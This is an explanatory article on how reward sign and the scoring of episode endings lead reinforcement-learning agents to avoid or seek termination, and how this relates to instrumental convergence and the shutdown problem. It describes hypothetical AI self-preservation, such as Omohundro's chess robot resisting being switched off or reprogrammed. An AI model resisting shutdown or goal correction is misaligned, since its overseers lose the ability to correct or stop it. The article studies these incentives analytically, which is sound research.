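# Reward sign, episode endings and instrumental self-preservation

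## Why the sign of a reward can make an agent avoid or seek the end

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a video game or a simulated road. After each action it receives a number, called a reward, and it gradually comes to favour the actions that bring the largest total reward. Most of these tasks end at some point, for example when a robot falls over, a car crashes or a player wins, and the environment then restarts. An agent that receives a positive reward at every step before the end will often learn to delay the end, even though nobody rewarded survival itself. If the step rewards are negative, the same learning algorithm can produce an agent that hurries to the end, even by crashing if that is quickest.

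The pattern resembles the argument that almost any goal gives a capable AI system a reason to avoid shutdown, because the system can do nothing more for its goal once it is off. That argument rests on a thesis called instrumental convergence. How closely the pattern matches it depends partly on how learning algorithms score the end of a task.

### Rewards, returns and endings

At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action by some rule (its policy) and receives a step reward, meaning the reward for a step taken while the task is still running. The learning algorithm tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on. Usually later rewards weigh less in that sum. Each further step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor between 0 and 1, written γ:

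return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps after the next reward counts for about 0.35. At γ = 1, there is no discounting, so every reward counts in full. When researchers write that an agent "prefers" one course of action to another, they mean that the first has the higher expected return and that training pushes the policy towards it, without implying anything about an inner life.

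Designers normally base the reward on the task, such as points in a game or distance covered by a walking robot. An intrinsic reward is one that the agent computes for itself. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) ran agents on curiosity alone in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. A neural network predicts what the agent will observe next, and the reward is the squared error of that prediction, so unfamiliar situations give larger rewards than familiar ones. A squared error cannot be negative, so these agents never receive a negative step reward.

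An episode is one run of a task from start to finish. *Handling Time Limits*, a documentation page for the widely used Gymnasium library of training environments, distinguishes two ways an episode can end. Termination means the agent reaches a terminal state that is part of the task's definition, for instance by succeeding, failing or falling down. Truncation means something outside the task, typically a time limit set by the experimenter, stops an episode that could have continued. The done signal tells the learning algorithm that an episode has ended. OpenAI Gym, Gymnasium's predecessor, used a single done flag for both cases until version 0.26.

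### What an ending is worth

The difference matters because of the way algorithms learn about the future. Most of them keep an estimate of each state's value, which is the return the agent can expect from there. After each step they move the estimate for the old state towards a target: the reward just received, plus γ times the estimated value of the new state. At a true end no further step follows, so the second part has to go. Gymnasium's recommended code removes it with one factor:

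target = reward + γ × (1 − terminated) × value of next state

Here "terminated" is 1 at a true end and 0 at every other step. At a true end, the algorithm multiplies its estimate of the next state's value by zero. When an episode is truncated, the flag stays at 0, so the algorithm keeps that estimate.

*ReBound* (2026), a paper on agile driving, uses the same formula with a collision as the flag. The target for a step that causes a crash is that step's reward alone, so the estimates describe the return up to the first crash. The formula drops the term for rewards after a crash, which gives a wrecked car a value of exactly zero without an engineer having to choose that number.

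There is a second way to write down this convention, which uses an absorbing state, a state that the agent can never leave. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, send each finished episode into such a state, where every later step pays 0, and can then treat tasks with and without endings in one notation. Seen this way, to end an episode is to swap all the remaining step rewards for an endless row of zeros. The agent prefers to continue exactly when the return from continuing is greater than zero. If the step reward is a constant r and the task could run for ever, that return is

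r + γr + γ²r + … = r/(1 − γ),

which comes to 10r at γ = 0.9 and 100r at γ = 0.99. So with a constant reward the sign settles the matter and the size does not. A thousandth of a point per step is enough to make continuing the better course, and a cost of a thousandth is enough to make stopping better.

When an ending carries its own reward or penalty, the size of the rewards matters as well as their sign. A penalty for dying does not by itself guarantee that an agent avoids death. Suppose a driving agent receives −5 for crashing, which ends the episode, and −1 for every step on the road. At γ = 0.9, driving forever gives a total discounted reward of −10, so the agent does better to crash at once.

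A penalty can also produce avoidance where no step reward is positive. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) studies agents whose human supervisor can trigger an emergency stop, which ends the run. In one task, the stop comes when a lander descends too quickly near the ground. An earlier method, RLIF, which learns only to avoid interventions, produced a lander that stayed away from the ground. If a stop gives a reward of −1 and every other step gives 0, a craft that lands gently and one that never lands both score 0, the highest possible score, so nothing in the reward favours landing.

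Engineers sometimes make deliberate use of the zero reward that follows the end of an episode. *HuMBLE* (2026), a method for training robots to move based on human motion, includes a constant positive survival term in the reward at every step to discourage early termination and keep the total reward positive. These aims are much the same, because if the total were negative at each step, the controller could do best by falling over immediately and ending the episode.

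### When the sign is an accident

In other systems, the sign of the reward was chosen without considering how episodes end. Adversarial imitation learning trains an agent to copy an expert. A classifier, called the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a given move came from the expert rather than the agent, and the agent earns more reward when D is higher for its own moves. Two common formulas for this reward are −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive. Both increase as the imitation improves, so in theory either should work.

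Kostrikov and colleagues showed that the choice of reward formula matters a good deal when endings are worth zero. The positive formula rewards the agent for staying alive, however the discriminator classifies its moves. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this fault survival bias, because the agent may loop in the environment to collect more reward and leave the task undone. The negative formula penalises every step, which encourages the agent to end the episode sooner. A third formula, the difference of two logarithms, can be positive or negative, and it causes trouble early in training. An untrained agent is easy to tell from an expert, so its rewards are mostly negative at first, and it commonly learns to finish the episode early instead of learning to imitate.

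Their worked example has three states, and the expert goes from the start to the middle to the goal. By their figures, a fully trained discriminator gives a reward of about 0.3 for the first move and 0.477 for the second. It gives almost no reward for a step back from the middle to the start, since the expert never takes one. At γ = 0.99, the expert's route has a return of 0.3 + 0.99 × 0.477, or about 0.77. An agent that steps back once from the middle and then follows the route to the goal gets the 0.3 reward twice, for a return of about 1.06. The expert's route would have the higher return only if the reward for the first move were less than about a fiftieth of the reward for the second.

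*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) turns this example into two tests. The agent can alternate between two states until time runs out, or move to a terminal state and end the episode early. Every reward is +1 in EarlyTerm+ and −1 in EarlyTerm−. The researchers ran three implementations of GAIL, a standard adversarial imitation algorithm. Two of them matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random behaviour on EarlyTerm−. The third succeeded on EarlyTerm− and failed on EarlyTerm+. The same algorithm therefore produced agents that either delayed the end or hurried towards it, depending on the implementation. A good score on an ordinary benchmark can also mislead, because an agent whose bias suits the task will look like a competent imitator.

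### Adding a constant to every reward

These cases have a common structure, which a constant shift brings out. Suppose a designer adds the same number c to every step reward and leaves the value of ending at zero. An episode of T steps then gains

c + γc + … + γ^(T−1)c = c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ),

or simply cT without discounting. The gain depends on T, so long episodes and short ones gain unequally. For c = 1 the amounts are as follows.

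| Discount factor | Gain over 5 steps | Gain over 50 steps | Gain if the task never ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.10 | 9.95 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 4.90 | 39.50 | 100 |
| 1 | 5 | 50 | no finite sum |

Discounting limits the effect. At γ = 0.9, an agent gains almost nothing by extending an episode from 50 steps to 500, because all the steps after the fiftieth add only about 0.05 in total. At γ = 0.99, it gains much more from a longer episode.

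In a task that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward raises the value of every policy by the same c/(1 − γ), so the ranking of policies does not change. A designer could shift all the rewards from positive to negative without changing which policy is best, because only the differences between rewards matter. The sign matters when a task can end, because the value of ending stays fixed while the other values change with c.

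De Asis, Elsayed and He (2026), in *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems*, explain that subtracting a large enough constant from every reward makes it best to terminate as quickly as possible, while adding a large enough constant makes it best to prolong the episode. Subtracting the average reward can speed up learning in tasks that never end, and they wanted the same benefit in episodic tasks without changing which policy is best. They therefore shift the value of ending as well, from 0 to c/(1 − γ) in the notation used here. An episode of T steps then receives an extra γ^T × c/(1 − γ) when it ends. Together with the gain from the steps themselves, this adds c/(1 − γ) to the return for every T, as in a task that never ends. The effect is the same as adding c to the reward on every step in the absorbing state too.

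### One task at three step rewards

In a small example without discounting, an agent chooses one of three options and cannot switch afterward. It can exit immediately for a reward of 0. It can walk to a goal, which takes 5 steps and ends the episode with a bonus of 10. Or it can go around a loop for 50 steps, after which the rules of the task end the episode with no bonus. Each step toward the goal or around the loop gives the same step reward.

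| Step reward | Exit at once | Reach the goal | Loop | Best course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 0 | 12.5 | 25 | loop |
| −0.5 | 0 | 7.5 | −25 | goal |
| −3 | 0 | −5 | −150 | exit |

The three rows have the same bonus, layout and learning algorithm, and differ only in the step reward. At +0.5 the agent shows survival bias, passing up a bonus of 10 because 50 step rewards add up to more. At −3 it shows the opposite, termination bias, and passes up the same bonus because the rewards for the five steps leading to it total −15.

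Which outcome the agent chooses depends on the size of the step reward as well as its sign. With a step reward of r, the goal is worth 10 + 5r and the loop 50r, so looping is best only when r is above about 0.22, and exiting is best only when r is below −2. Between those limits, the agent goes to the goal, as its designer presumably intended. Some positive step rewards are therefore harmless here. At +0.1, for example, the goal is worth 10.5 and the loop only 5. The limits depend on the rest of the task. A bonus of 100 would move them to −20 and about 2.2. With the original bonus but a loop that could last 500 steps instead of 50, the upper limit would drop to about 0.02, and a step reward of 0.1 would keep the agent looping.

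The agent in the middle row loses half a point per step and could exit without penalty. It stays in the task anyway, because exiting would prevent it from reaching the goal, which also ends the episode.

### The chess robot

The standard illustration of the argument about real shutdown is a chess-playing robot. Omohundro (2008) argued that such a robot will resist being turned off unless its designers take special precautions, and that it will also try to copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, explained that a robot that is off plays no more chess, so it will place very low value on actions that allow someone to switch it off and will act to prevent that outcome. The argument requires only that the system choose the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whether it runs on neural networks, theorem provers or anything else. Omohundro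 (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, conceded that the argument does not apply to some "perverse" goals, such as the goal of turning oneself off, but set them aside as irrelevant to most real systems.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave the idea its usual general form. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental value as a means. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain instrumental values, because attaining them would raise an agent's chances of realising its goal for "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Bostrom's first example is self-preservation. An agent whose goal concerns the future can often do more for that goal later if it still exists, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no final value on its own survival.

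Keeping one's goals unchanged is another example. The chess robot in *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) resists a programmer who wants it to play checkers too, because it would then play less chess. Bostrom considers keeping goals unchanged more fundamental than survival for software that can copy itself, because such an agent need not care about any particular copy.

Bostrom also objects to Omohundro's word for these tendencies, "drives", because it suggests a psychological tug. Filing a tax return is a fairly convergent means for people in modern societies, but nobody has a drive to do it. The same caution applies to a simulated agent going in circles. The thesis requires only that the agent have a goal that survival would serve, and it doesn't require a fear of death.

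The argument from the thesis to shutdown avoidance is short, but it needs assumptions. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets it out in three stages: self-preservation improves an agent's chances of achieving its goals, across a wide range of goals and situations; agents with those goals are therefore likely to pursue self-preservation; and they are therefore likely to avoid shutdown, since doing so is a special case of self-preservation. Thorstad objects that an agent may have several final goals. If one of them is respect for human preferences, it may conflict with survival, and survival can serve one goal without serving the whole set. The objection doesn't apply to the chess robot only because chess is its sole goal.

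Each good game adds a positive reward to the chess robot's return, and being off adds nothing, so its return from continuing exceeds zero. The same is true of the agent that loops at +0.5 a step. But the robot's zero is a fact about the world, since machines without power do not play chess, whereas the looping agent's zero comes from a factor in the code that a designer could have set differently. The looping agent also earns its reward just by running, while Bostrom's argument concerns agents that survive for the sake of something else. The agent at −0.5 looks more like the robot in this respect, because it is penalized at every step and still does not take the exit. The agent at −3 leaves at the first opportunity, although nobody gave it the perverse goal of turning itself off. It is unclear whether the looping agent is a small model of the chess robot or only behaves like one.

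## The view that curious agents avoiding death show instrumental self-preservation

A curious agent resembles the chess robot more closely than the looping agent does, because it is rewarded for something other than continuing to run. It earns reward from observations it cannot yet predict, and it has to stay in the game to reach them. Right after quoting Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of Atari video games, where avoiding virtual death is "instrumental for both completing the game and for optimizing curiosity". It cites Burda and colleagues for this example.

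Turner and colleagues call an action convergently instrumental when it helps with a range of objectives. The example fits this definition, though it covers only two objectives. One agent collects points and another collects surprises. Neither is rewarded for staying alive, but both do better if they dodge the monsters. The remark is a single sentence in a survey of related work, separate from the paper's theorems about optimal policies. It matters because most statements of the general claim concern systems that do not exist yet. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), for instance, makes the claim when discussing how AI agents might go rogue. If Atari agents avoid death for this reason, researchers can study the mechanism in a case simple enough to analyze in detail.

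### A reward for prediction errors

In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues measure the prediction error on features, the lists of numbers into which one neural network, φ, turns each screen. Another network, f, predicts the features of the next screen from the current screen x and the action a, which gives the reward

r = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

The researchers keep training f on the agent's own experience, so places that once paid well stop paying.

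The lower limit of zero is partly a matter of convention. The squared error comes from a more general quantity, surprisal, which is −log p for an outcome to which the model gave probability p. When outcomes are continuous, p is a density and can exceed 1, so surprisal can be negative. For a single feature and a bell-shaped prediction with variance σ²,

−log p = error²/(2σ²) + ½ log(2πσ²).

At σ² = 0.1 the last term is about −0.23, so an agent that received the full surprisal would get a small negative reward on every step it predicted well. Burda and colleagues keep the error but leave out this constant. They also divide the rewards by a running measure of their spread, which changes a reward's size but not its sign.

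Some newer methods use a non-negative exploration signal for practical reasons. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained to cancel the output of a fixed random network on the states the agent has visited, so any remainder indicates an unfamiliar state. The remainder can be positive or negative. They found that passing its absolute value back from later steps to earlier ones gave a more stable signal and better exploration than passing back the signed value.

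An intrinsic reward can also be negative throughout. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) analyses a machine with an alarm that rings once or never. At the start, the agent picks one of two permanent modes. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then leaves the display dark. In play, the display shows a digit and a random colour after each button press, but the agent doesn't learn whether the alarm will ring. Two rewards depend on q, the probability that the agent's forecast gave to what it then saw. Shannon is −log₂ q, which is never negative, and Square is −q, which is never positive.

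Each display step in play mode has two equally likely outcomes, worth +1 under Shannon and −½ under Square. A dark display is certain, so it is worth 0 under Shannon and −1 under Square. Viteri and colleagues prove that both rewards favour play at every discount factor below 1. They study this as a failure to explore, since both agents give up a real answer for random colours. The result matters more here because rewards of opposite sign produce the same behaviour on a machine that never ends an episode.

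### Fifty-four environments without a score

Burda and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two simulated robot tasks, two mazes, and a version of Pong with a curious agent at each paddle. They used the game score only to measure how well the agents played. They also removed the done signal, because it can reveal information about the task. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, a reward of +1 for each step alive and 0 on death is enough to produce a high score without curiosity. Earlier experiments without a game score had neglected this problem.

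Without the end-of-episode signal, the algorithm kept counting rewards after a death and treated the opening screen of a new game as the next state. Death was then just another transition, "to be avoided only if it is boring". The agents did avoid it, and Burda and colleagues explain that dying returns the agent to the start of the game, which it has seen many times and predicts well. In Breakout, the pattern of bricks becomes more complicated and harder to predict over a long run of hits, but running out of lives restores the familiar uniform wall. By their account, the agent stays alive to keep seeing unfamiliar patterns and scores points as a by-product.

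Across the Atari games, agents using features trained to reveal which action had been taken scored higher than a randomly acting agent in 75% of cases. Agents using features from an untrained random network did so in 70%. Beating random play is a weak test, and in a few games, including Atlantis and IceHockey, curiosity did not lead to good play. But with 2,048 copies of the game running in parallel, a curious agent discovered 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. In two-player Pong, where the score is uninformative because the agent plays both sides, the rallies grew longer until they broke the emulator, which began cycling through background colours.

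This is the best experimental support for the remark by Turner and colleagues. The agents learned to stay alive even though nobody rewarded survival and no flag marked death. But the Breakout result has another possible explanation. Hitting the ball changes the wall, which may immediately earn some reward for surprise, so even an agent that ignored the future could have a reason to hit it. Burda and colleagues infer the role of the reset from the reward formula and from watching the agents play. A better test would be to restart the agent somewhere unfamiliar after each death and see whether it still avoids dying.

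### Alice and the game over

A television that shows random images is never predictable, so a curious agent rewarded for prediction error keeps earning reward for as long as it watches. When Burda and colleagues put such a television in one of their mazes, it slowed learning drastically. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) replaced the prediction problem with one that has no randomness. The method keeps one neural network fixed at its random starting values and trains a second to reproduce its output on the screens the agent has seen. The bonus is the squared difference between the two outputs. Like the earlier reward, it is largest on unfamiliar screens and never negative.

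The same paper compares episodic returns, which stop at a game over as they do with a done signal, with non-episodic returns, which continue into the next game. The argument for non-episodic returns uses the example of Alice, a human player attempting a tricky manoeuvre to reach a suspected secret room. If Alice were an episodic learner, her future return after a game over would be exactly zero, which might make her much too cautious. The real penalty for her is the tedium of replaying the opening.

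For example, suppose staying put is worth 50 to Alice, the secret room is worth 100, and the manoeuvre succeeds 40% of the time. If a game over is worth 0, the attempt is worth 0.4 × 100 = 40, so she should stay put. If she can restart after a game over and make discoveries worth 30, the attempt is worth 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 30 = 58, so she should try it.

The experiments used *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game full of traps. Its first level has 24 rooms, and its rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. Among agents trained on the bonus alone, the non-episodic ones found more rooms and scored more points. At a discount factor of 0.999, one run reached 21 rooms. When the researchers added the game score to the reward, agents with non-episodic curiosity still found more rooms, but by a smaller margin, and the average scores were similar. The best agent in the paper often found 22 of the 24 rooms, and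 one run visited all of them.

These results complicate the instrumental reading. An episodic agent avoids death because the algorithm counts no reward after it, and this made the agent explore less well. Staying alive has value for curiosity in these games, but the done signal makes the agent overvalue survival.

Burda and colleagues kept the game score episodic. If points also counted across games, an agent could find a reward near the start, get itself killed, collect the reward again and repeat the cycle forever, which would make dying, rather than avoiding death, instrumentally useful. The agent therefore keeps two value estimates, or value heads, which the algorithm adds together. One predicts future points up to the game over, and the other predicts future novelty, including novelty after the game over.

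Once the trained agents had collected the points they could reliably get, they often played with dangerous objects, jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. The researchers suggest that these interactions stay novel because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. The bonus also rose at several points where the agent lost a life. The jumping fits the instrumental view quite well. An agent that values survival only for the novelty it brings should accept some danger when the danger is itself novel, whereas an agent with survival as a final goal would keep well away from the skull.

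### Death with and without the done signal

Turner and colleagues' remark can describe two different situations, and a numerical example shows the difference. An agent on unfamiliar ground earns a bonus of 1 per step for as long as it lives. If it dies and the game restarts, it earns only 0.1 per step for 50 steps, until it reaches unfamiliar ground and earns 1 per step again. The discount factor is 0.99. The second row of the table shows the same case with every reward lowered by 2.

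| Rewards | Stay alive | Die, with done signal | Die, without done signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 100 | 0 | 64.5 |
| Each lowered by 2 | −100 | 0 | −135.5 |

With the done signal, the agent loses everything by dying in the top row and gains 100 by dying in the bottom row. Death is a real end for the algorithm, but whether the agent avoids it depends on where the designer set the zero of the reward scale. Without the signal, staying alive is better by about 35.5 in both rows, because a constant shift applies equally before and after the restart. Survival is then a real means to novelty, and no choice of sign can reverse the preference. However, the agent is avoiding 50 dull steps, whereas the chess robot would miss every future game.

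The analogy with shutdown needs an agent that has an instrumental motive to avoid a permanent end. The Atari agents without a done signal have the instrumental motive, but death is not permanent for them. Agents with the signal do face an end, but they avoid it because of the sign of their reward.

In *Is Curiosity All You Need?* (2021), Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid robot whose only reward was prediction error, squashed into the range from 0 to 1. Each episode lasted at most 200 steps and ended early, cutting off reward, if the robot's hips tilted more than 15 degrees from upright. The robot spent roughly the first 2,000 of its 100,000 episodes learning to balance. Groth and colleagues call this unsurprising, since a longer episode gives more chances to accumulate reward, and they describe avoidance of "death" as a natural by-product of curiosity with a positive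 reward.

The condition "with a positive reward" matters because a constant bonus of +1 per step would also have taught the robot to balance. The first 2,000 episodes are therefore weak evidence about curiosity. The later episodes are stronger evidence. After about 40,000 episodes the robot could catch itself when falling backwards, and it later found a way to sit down without breaking the tilt rule. A constant bonus gives a robot that can already stand no extra reward for doing either.

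Experimenters sometimes remove the score but keep the signal from episode endings. *Interesting Object, Curious Agent* (2021) trains agents on intrinsic reward only, but states in which the agent can die remain terminal. A related problem has turned up in language models. *Count Counts* (2025) describes an exploration bonus for models that are learning to reason, based on uncertainty about the value of a line of reasoning. In its example, the uncertainty of a path of H steps is √H, but a designer who adds up a bonus of 1 per step gets H, which for 100 steps is 100 instead of 10. The paper warns that this error makes the agent too optimistic and prolongs its exploration of long paths. A model with the summed bonus would write at length because each step adds to its reward, which is also why the looping agent loops.

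*Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) is a recent example of learning without episode endings. Its update rule adds a random network distillation bonus to the task reward and subtracts a running average of the reward, so a below-average step counts as negative. It also adds the discounted value of the next state at every step, with no factor for termination. Negative step rewards therefore don't teach the agent to seek an ending, because the rule never treats a state as terminal with a value of zero.

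Once the done signal is removed, the restart must also be boring, and whether it is depends on which past states the bonus takes into account. *Deep Curiosity Search* (2018) records where the agent has been on a grid and wipes the grid when the agent loses all its lives, so every location counts as new again. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) distinguishes global bonuses, which compare a state with everything the agent has seen, from episodic bonuses, which start afresh each episode and do well in games that generate new levels.

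The earlier example reverses if the novelty record is wiped at death and the return continues past it. An agent that has used up the novelty around it might earn 0.1 per step by staying alive, but 1 per step for 50 steps after a restart. Dying would then increase its return by about 35.5. Starting a new level after each death could have the same effect even if the record were never wiped. Curiosity therefore makes survival useful only in some environments, particularly those where death leads somewhere the agent already knows. Bostrom's thesis allows for this because it covers a wide range of situations, not all of them. But this means the Atari result depends partly on how arcade games restart.

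### What curiosity makes of a permanent end

A defender of the view could argue that the zero a done signal assigns is more than a bookkeeping convention, because it is the correct value of a permanent death for a curious agent, as it is for the chess robot. Suppose the agent is rewarded by squared prediction error, and the screen goes black and stays black. The agent's model would soon predict the black screen perfectly, so the prediction error would be zero on every later step. The return from then on would also be zero, which matches the value assigned by the done signal.

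This is probably the best argument for the view, and one family of intrinsic rewards builds it in. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, reward an agent for varied behaviour, measured by entropy. Entropy is high when many actions or next states are about equally likely and zero when only one is possible. They model death as an absorbing state where the only action is to stay, so its entropy is always zero and its value is zero too. They call the result a "survival instinct" and say the agent prefers survival only because it must survive to keep visiting new paths.

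Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, put such an agent on a grid of 25 squares with food in two opposite corners. It can store up to 30 units of energy and loses one per step. A meal adds 15, though a corner may be empty when the agent arrives. Running out of energy stops the agent permanently, unlike a game over in Breakout. The agent wandered widely and often switched between the two corners when it had more than about 15 units, and headed for food when it had less. Its reward has no term for food or energy, so eating and staying alive are both means of keeping its future behaviour varied.

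It is debatable whether survival is only a means for this agent. In *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization*, Kiefer (2025) reads the principle as making rewarding states a means to continuing to live, and equates living with exploring the space of possible actions and states. If that is right, the agent is closer to the looping agent than it first appears, because it is rewarded for having options, and having options mostly consists of being alive. Prediction error is a better example of survival as a means, because an agent can live a long time in a familiar room and earn almost no reward.

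The argument from the empty future also depends on the reward formula. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues consider a variant that measures entropy relative to choosing at random among the available actions. The reward for a step becomes the entropy of the agent's choice minus the logarithm of the number of available actions. An agent choosing evenly among nine actions gets log 9 − log 9 = 0, and a dead agent with one action also gets 0. If only the variety of actions counts, no living agent can score above 0, so the agent loses the reason to prefer life to death that the original formula gave it.

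The Square reward from the alarm machine fails in another way. A permanently dark display gives a reward of −1 per step, or −100 in total at a discount factor of 0.99. Random colours on every step would give a total of only −50, so an agent that scored its own shutdown by the same formula would prefer to keep the machine running. If shutdown instead sent a done signal, it would add no negative reward. The agent would then switch the machine off at once, even though a dark display still gets the lowest reward of anything it can see.

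Mylonas and Moreno-Bote met this problem when they compared their agent with one based on active inference, which minimises a penalty that rises when the agent expects to leave its preferred states or to receive uninformative observations. They gave starvation a preference of one in a million, which equals a penalty of 13.8 per step, or about 1,382 over an endless future at a discount factor of 0.99. When they set the penalty for death to zero instead, the agent ranked near-starvation above a full store of energy, except at settings where it almost always chose the lowest-penalty action. In their words, it was "rewarded for starving". For the main experiments they chose a penalty of 100, at which the agent both stayed alive and explored.

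## The view that the behaviour comes from how endings are scored

A second view of survival bias is that most cases come from the score given to an episode's ending. The active inference agent, for example, starved itself because of the penalty that Mylonas and Moreno-Bote attached to death. On this view, agents usually prolong an episode when its steps give positive reward, and hurry to end it when they give negative reward, because a software default scores the ending at zero. Whether the reward comes from curiosity or something else matters little. The idea was stated precisely in a 2016 paper about a theoretical agent that cannot be built. Most of the practical evidence comes from engineers who were training agents for other purposes.

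### Death as missing probability

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies AIXI, a mathematical idealisation of a general learner. At each step AIXI receives a percept, made up of an observation and a reward. It considers every computer program that might be producing these percepts, giving more weight to short programs and to those that have predicted well. It then picks the action with the highest expected return. This calculation is uncomputable, so AIXI is useful only for studying what an agent with unlimited reasoning power would do.

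Some of the programs get stuck, for example by printing ten percepts and then running for ever without printing an eleventh. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) explains that no algorithm can pick out these programs, so AIXI has to keep them all. The probabilities it gives to the possible next percepts can therefore add up to less than 1. Such a distribution is called a semimeasure. If AIXI gives 0.6 to one percept and 0.3 to the only other possible one, the remaining 0.1 belongs to no percept.

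Martin and colleagues interpret this missing tenth as the agent's estimate of the chance that it is about to die. They use "death" to mean only that the agent receives no more percepts and takes no more actions. This interpretation suits the formalism quite well, because an agent of this type is a rule that turns a history ending in a percept into an action, and if no new percept arrives, the rule has no new input.

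The absorbing state is a more familiar model of death, in which the agent receives the same percept, with the same reward, at every later step. Theorem 5 in the paper proves that this model is equivalent to the missing-probability model for any agent that maximises return, provided the reward in the death state is 0. Any environment with missing probability can be converted into a second one that sends the missing probability into a death state. A policy's value is the sum, over possible histories, of each history's discounted rewards multiplied by its probability. Histories in which the agent is alive contribute the same amount in both environments, and steps spent in the death state contribute nothing because their reward is 0. Every policy therefore has the same value in both environments, so the agent behaves the same way in both.

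So an agent can act as if death had a value of zero, although that number appears nowhere in its design. Ordinary reinforcement learning software produces the same result more explicitly, through the done signal.

### Two theorems about certain death

The next two theorems concern AIμ, a simpler agent that already knows how its environment works. This removes any question about what the agent has learned. (AIXI has to learn about its environment, and its beliefs about its own survival are a separate matter.)

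An action's value weights each future reward by the probability of receiving it. If one of AIμ's actions leads to certain death, that probability is 0 for every future reward, so the action's value is 0, whatever the rewards would have been.

Theorem 7 covers rewards that are never negative. Martin and colleagues assume that the agent always has at least one action whose value isn't zero, since otherwise it has no interesting choice to make. Because no reward is negative, that action's value must be greater than zero. The fatal action has a value of zero, so AIμ never takes it.

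Theorem 8 covers rewards that are always negative. Every action that leaves the agent alive then has a negative value, while a fatal action has a value of zero. AIμ therefore chooses a fatal action.

Death is the worst outcome for this agent when rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best when they lie between −1 and 0. Martin and colleagues call this surprising because in the standard theory, where probabilities add up to 1, adding a constant to all rewards doesn't change which policy is best. They conclude that the range of rewards works as a sort of dial for self-preservation, and briefly suggest using it as a safety device.

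### Moving the ending along with the rewards

The paper also explains how to prevent the flip. Death keeps a value of zero when the other rewards shift because the designer hasn't specified a value for it. If the designer adds an explicit death state and shifts its reward by the same amount as the rest, the shift no longer changes whether the agent seeks or avoids death.

A small example from Wyeth and Hutter can show this for a risk of death. An agent chooses between two actions at every step. The safe action gives a reward of 1. The risky action gives a reward of 2, but half the time the agent dies before receiving it. The reward at step t is multiplied by 1/2ᵗ. Always taking the safe action is then worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, and always taking the risky action is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3. The first row of the table gives these values, and the other two rows give the values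 when the rewards are lowered by 3.

| Safe and risky rewards | Reward per step after death | Value of always playing safe | Value of always taking the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| −2 and −1 | 0 | −2 | −0.33 |
| −2 and −1 | −3 | −2 | −2.33 |

In the middle row, the agent seeks death. In the bottom row, where the designer has also lowered the reward after death, playing safe is better by a third of a point, as it was at the start.

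The same example shows a limit of Theorem 7, which covers only certain death. Lowering the two rewards by 0.75 instead, to 0.25 and 1.25, while leaving death at zero keeps both rewards positive, but taking the risk is now worth about 0.42 and playing safe only 0.25. Positive rewards make an agent avoid certain death, but they don't guarantee that it will avoid a risk of death.

Wyeth and Hutter question whether the missing probability matches a real chance of death, since they know of no strong argument that it does. A program that stops printing may just be a poor predictor, in which case the missing probability represents ignorance about what comes next. One response is to ignore the programs that stop and scale up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1. An agent that had given 0.6 and 0.3 to two percepts would then use 2/3 and 1/3, and would assign no probability to death.

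Another response is to allow every possible way of assigning the missing tenth of probability. Wyeth and Hutter study the Choquet integral, which does this and here amounts to assuming the worst. When rewards range from 0 to 1, the worst continuation gives a reward of 0 at every step, so the agent acts exactly as if the gap were death. When they range from −1 to 0, it gives −1 at every step, and the agent has no reason to seek the gap. The death-seeking in Theorem 8 thus depends on a formula that scores missing probability at zero, and other reasonable formulas do not produce it.

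### Somebody has to set the value

Someone who holds the instrumental view can accept all this and reply that an agent that ranks outcomes must still rank being switched off against carrying on. Wyeth and Hutter make the same point within the theory, where anyone who interprets the missing probability as death has to assign a utility to histories that stop. If zero is an arbitrary choice, so are −3 and +10, and any of these values gives the agent some attitude to its own end. Calling the zero a convention therefore doesn't remove the incentive, and it leaves open the question of who set it.

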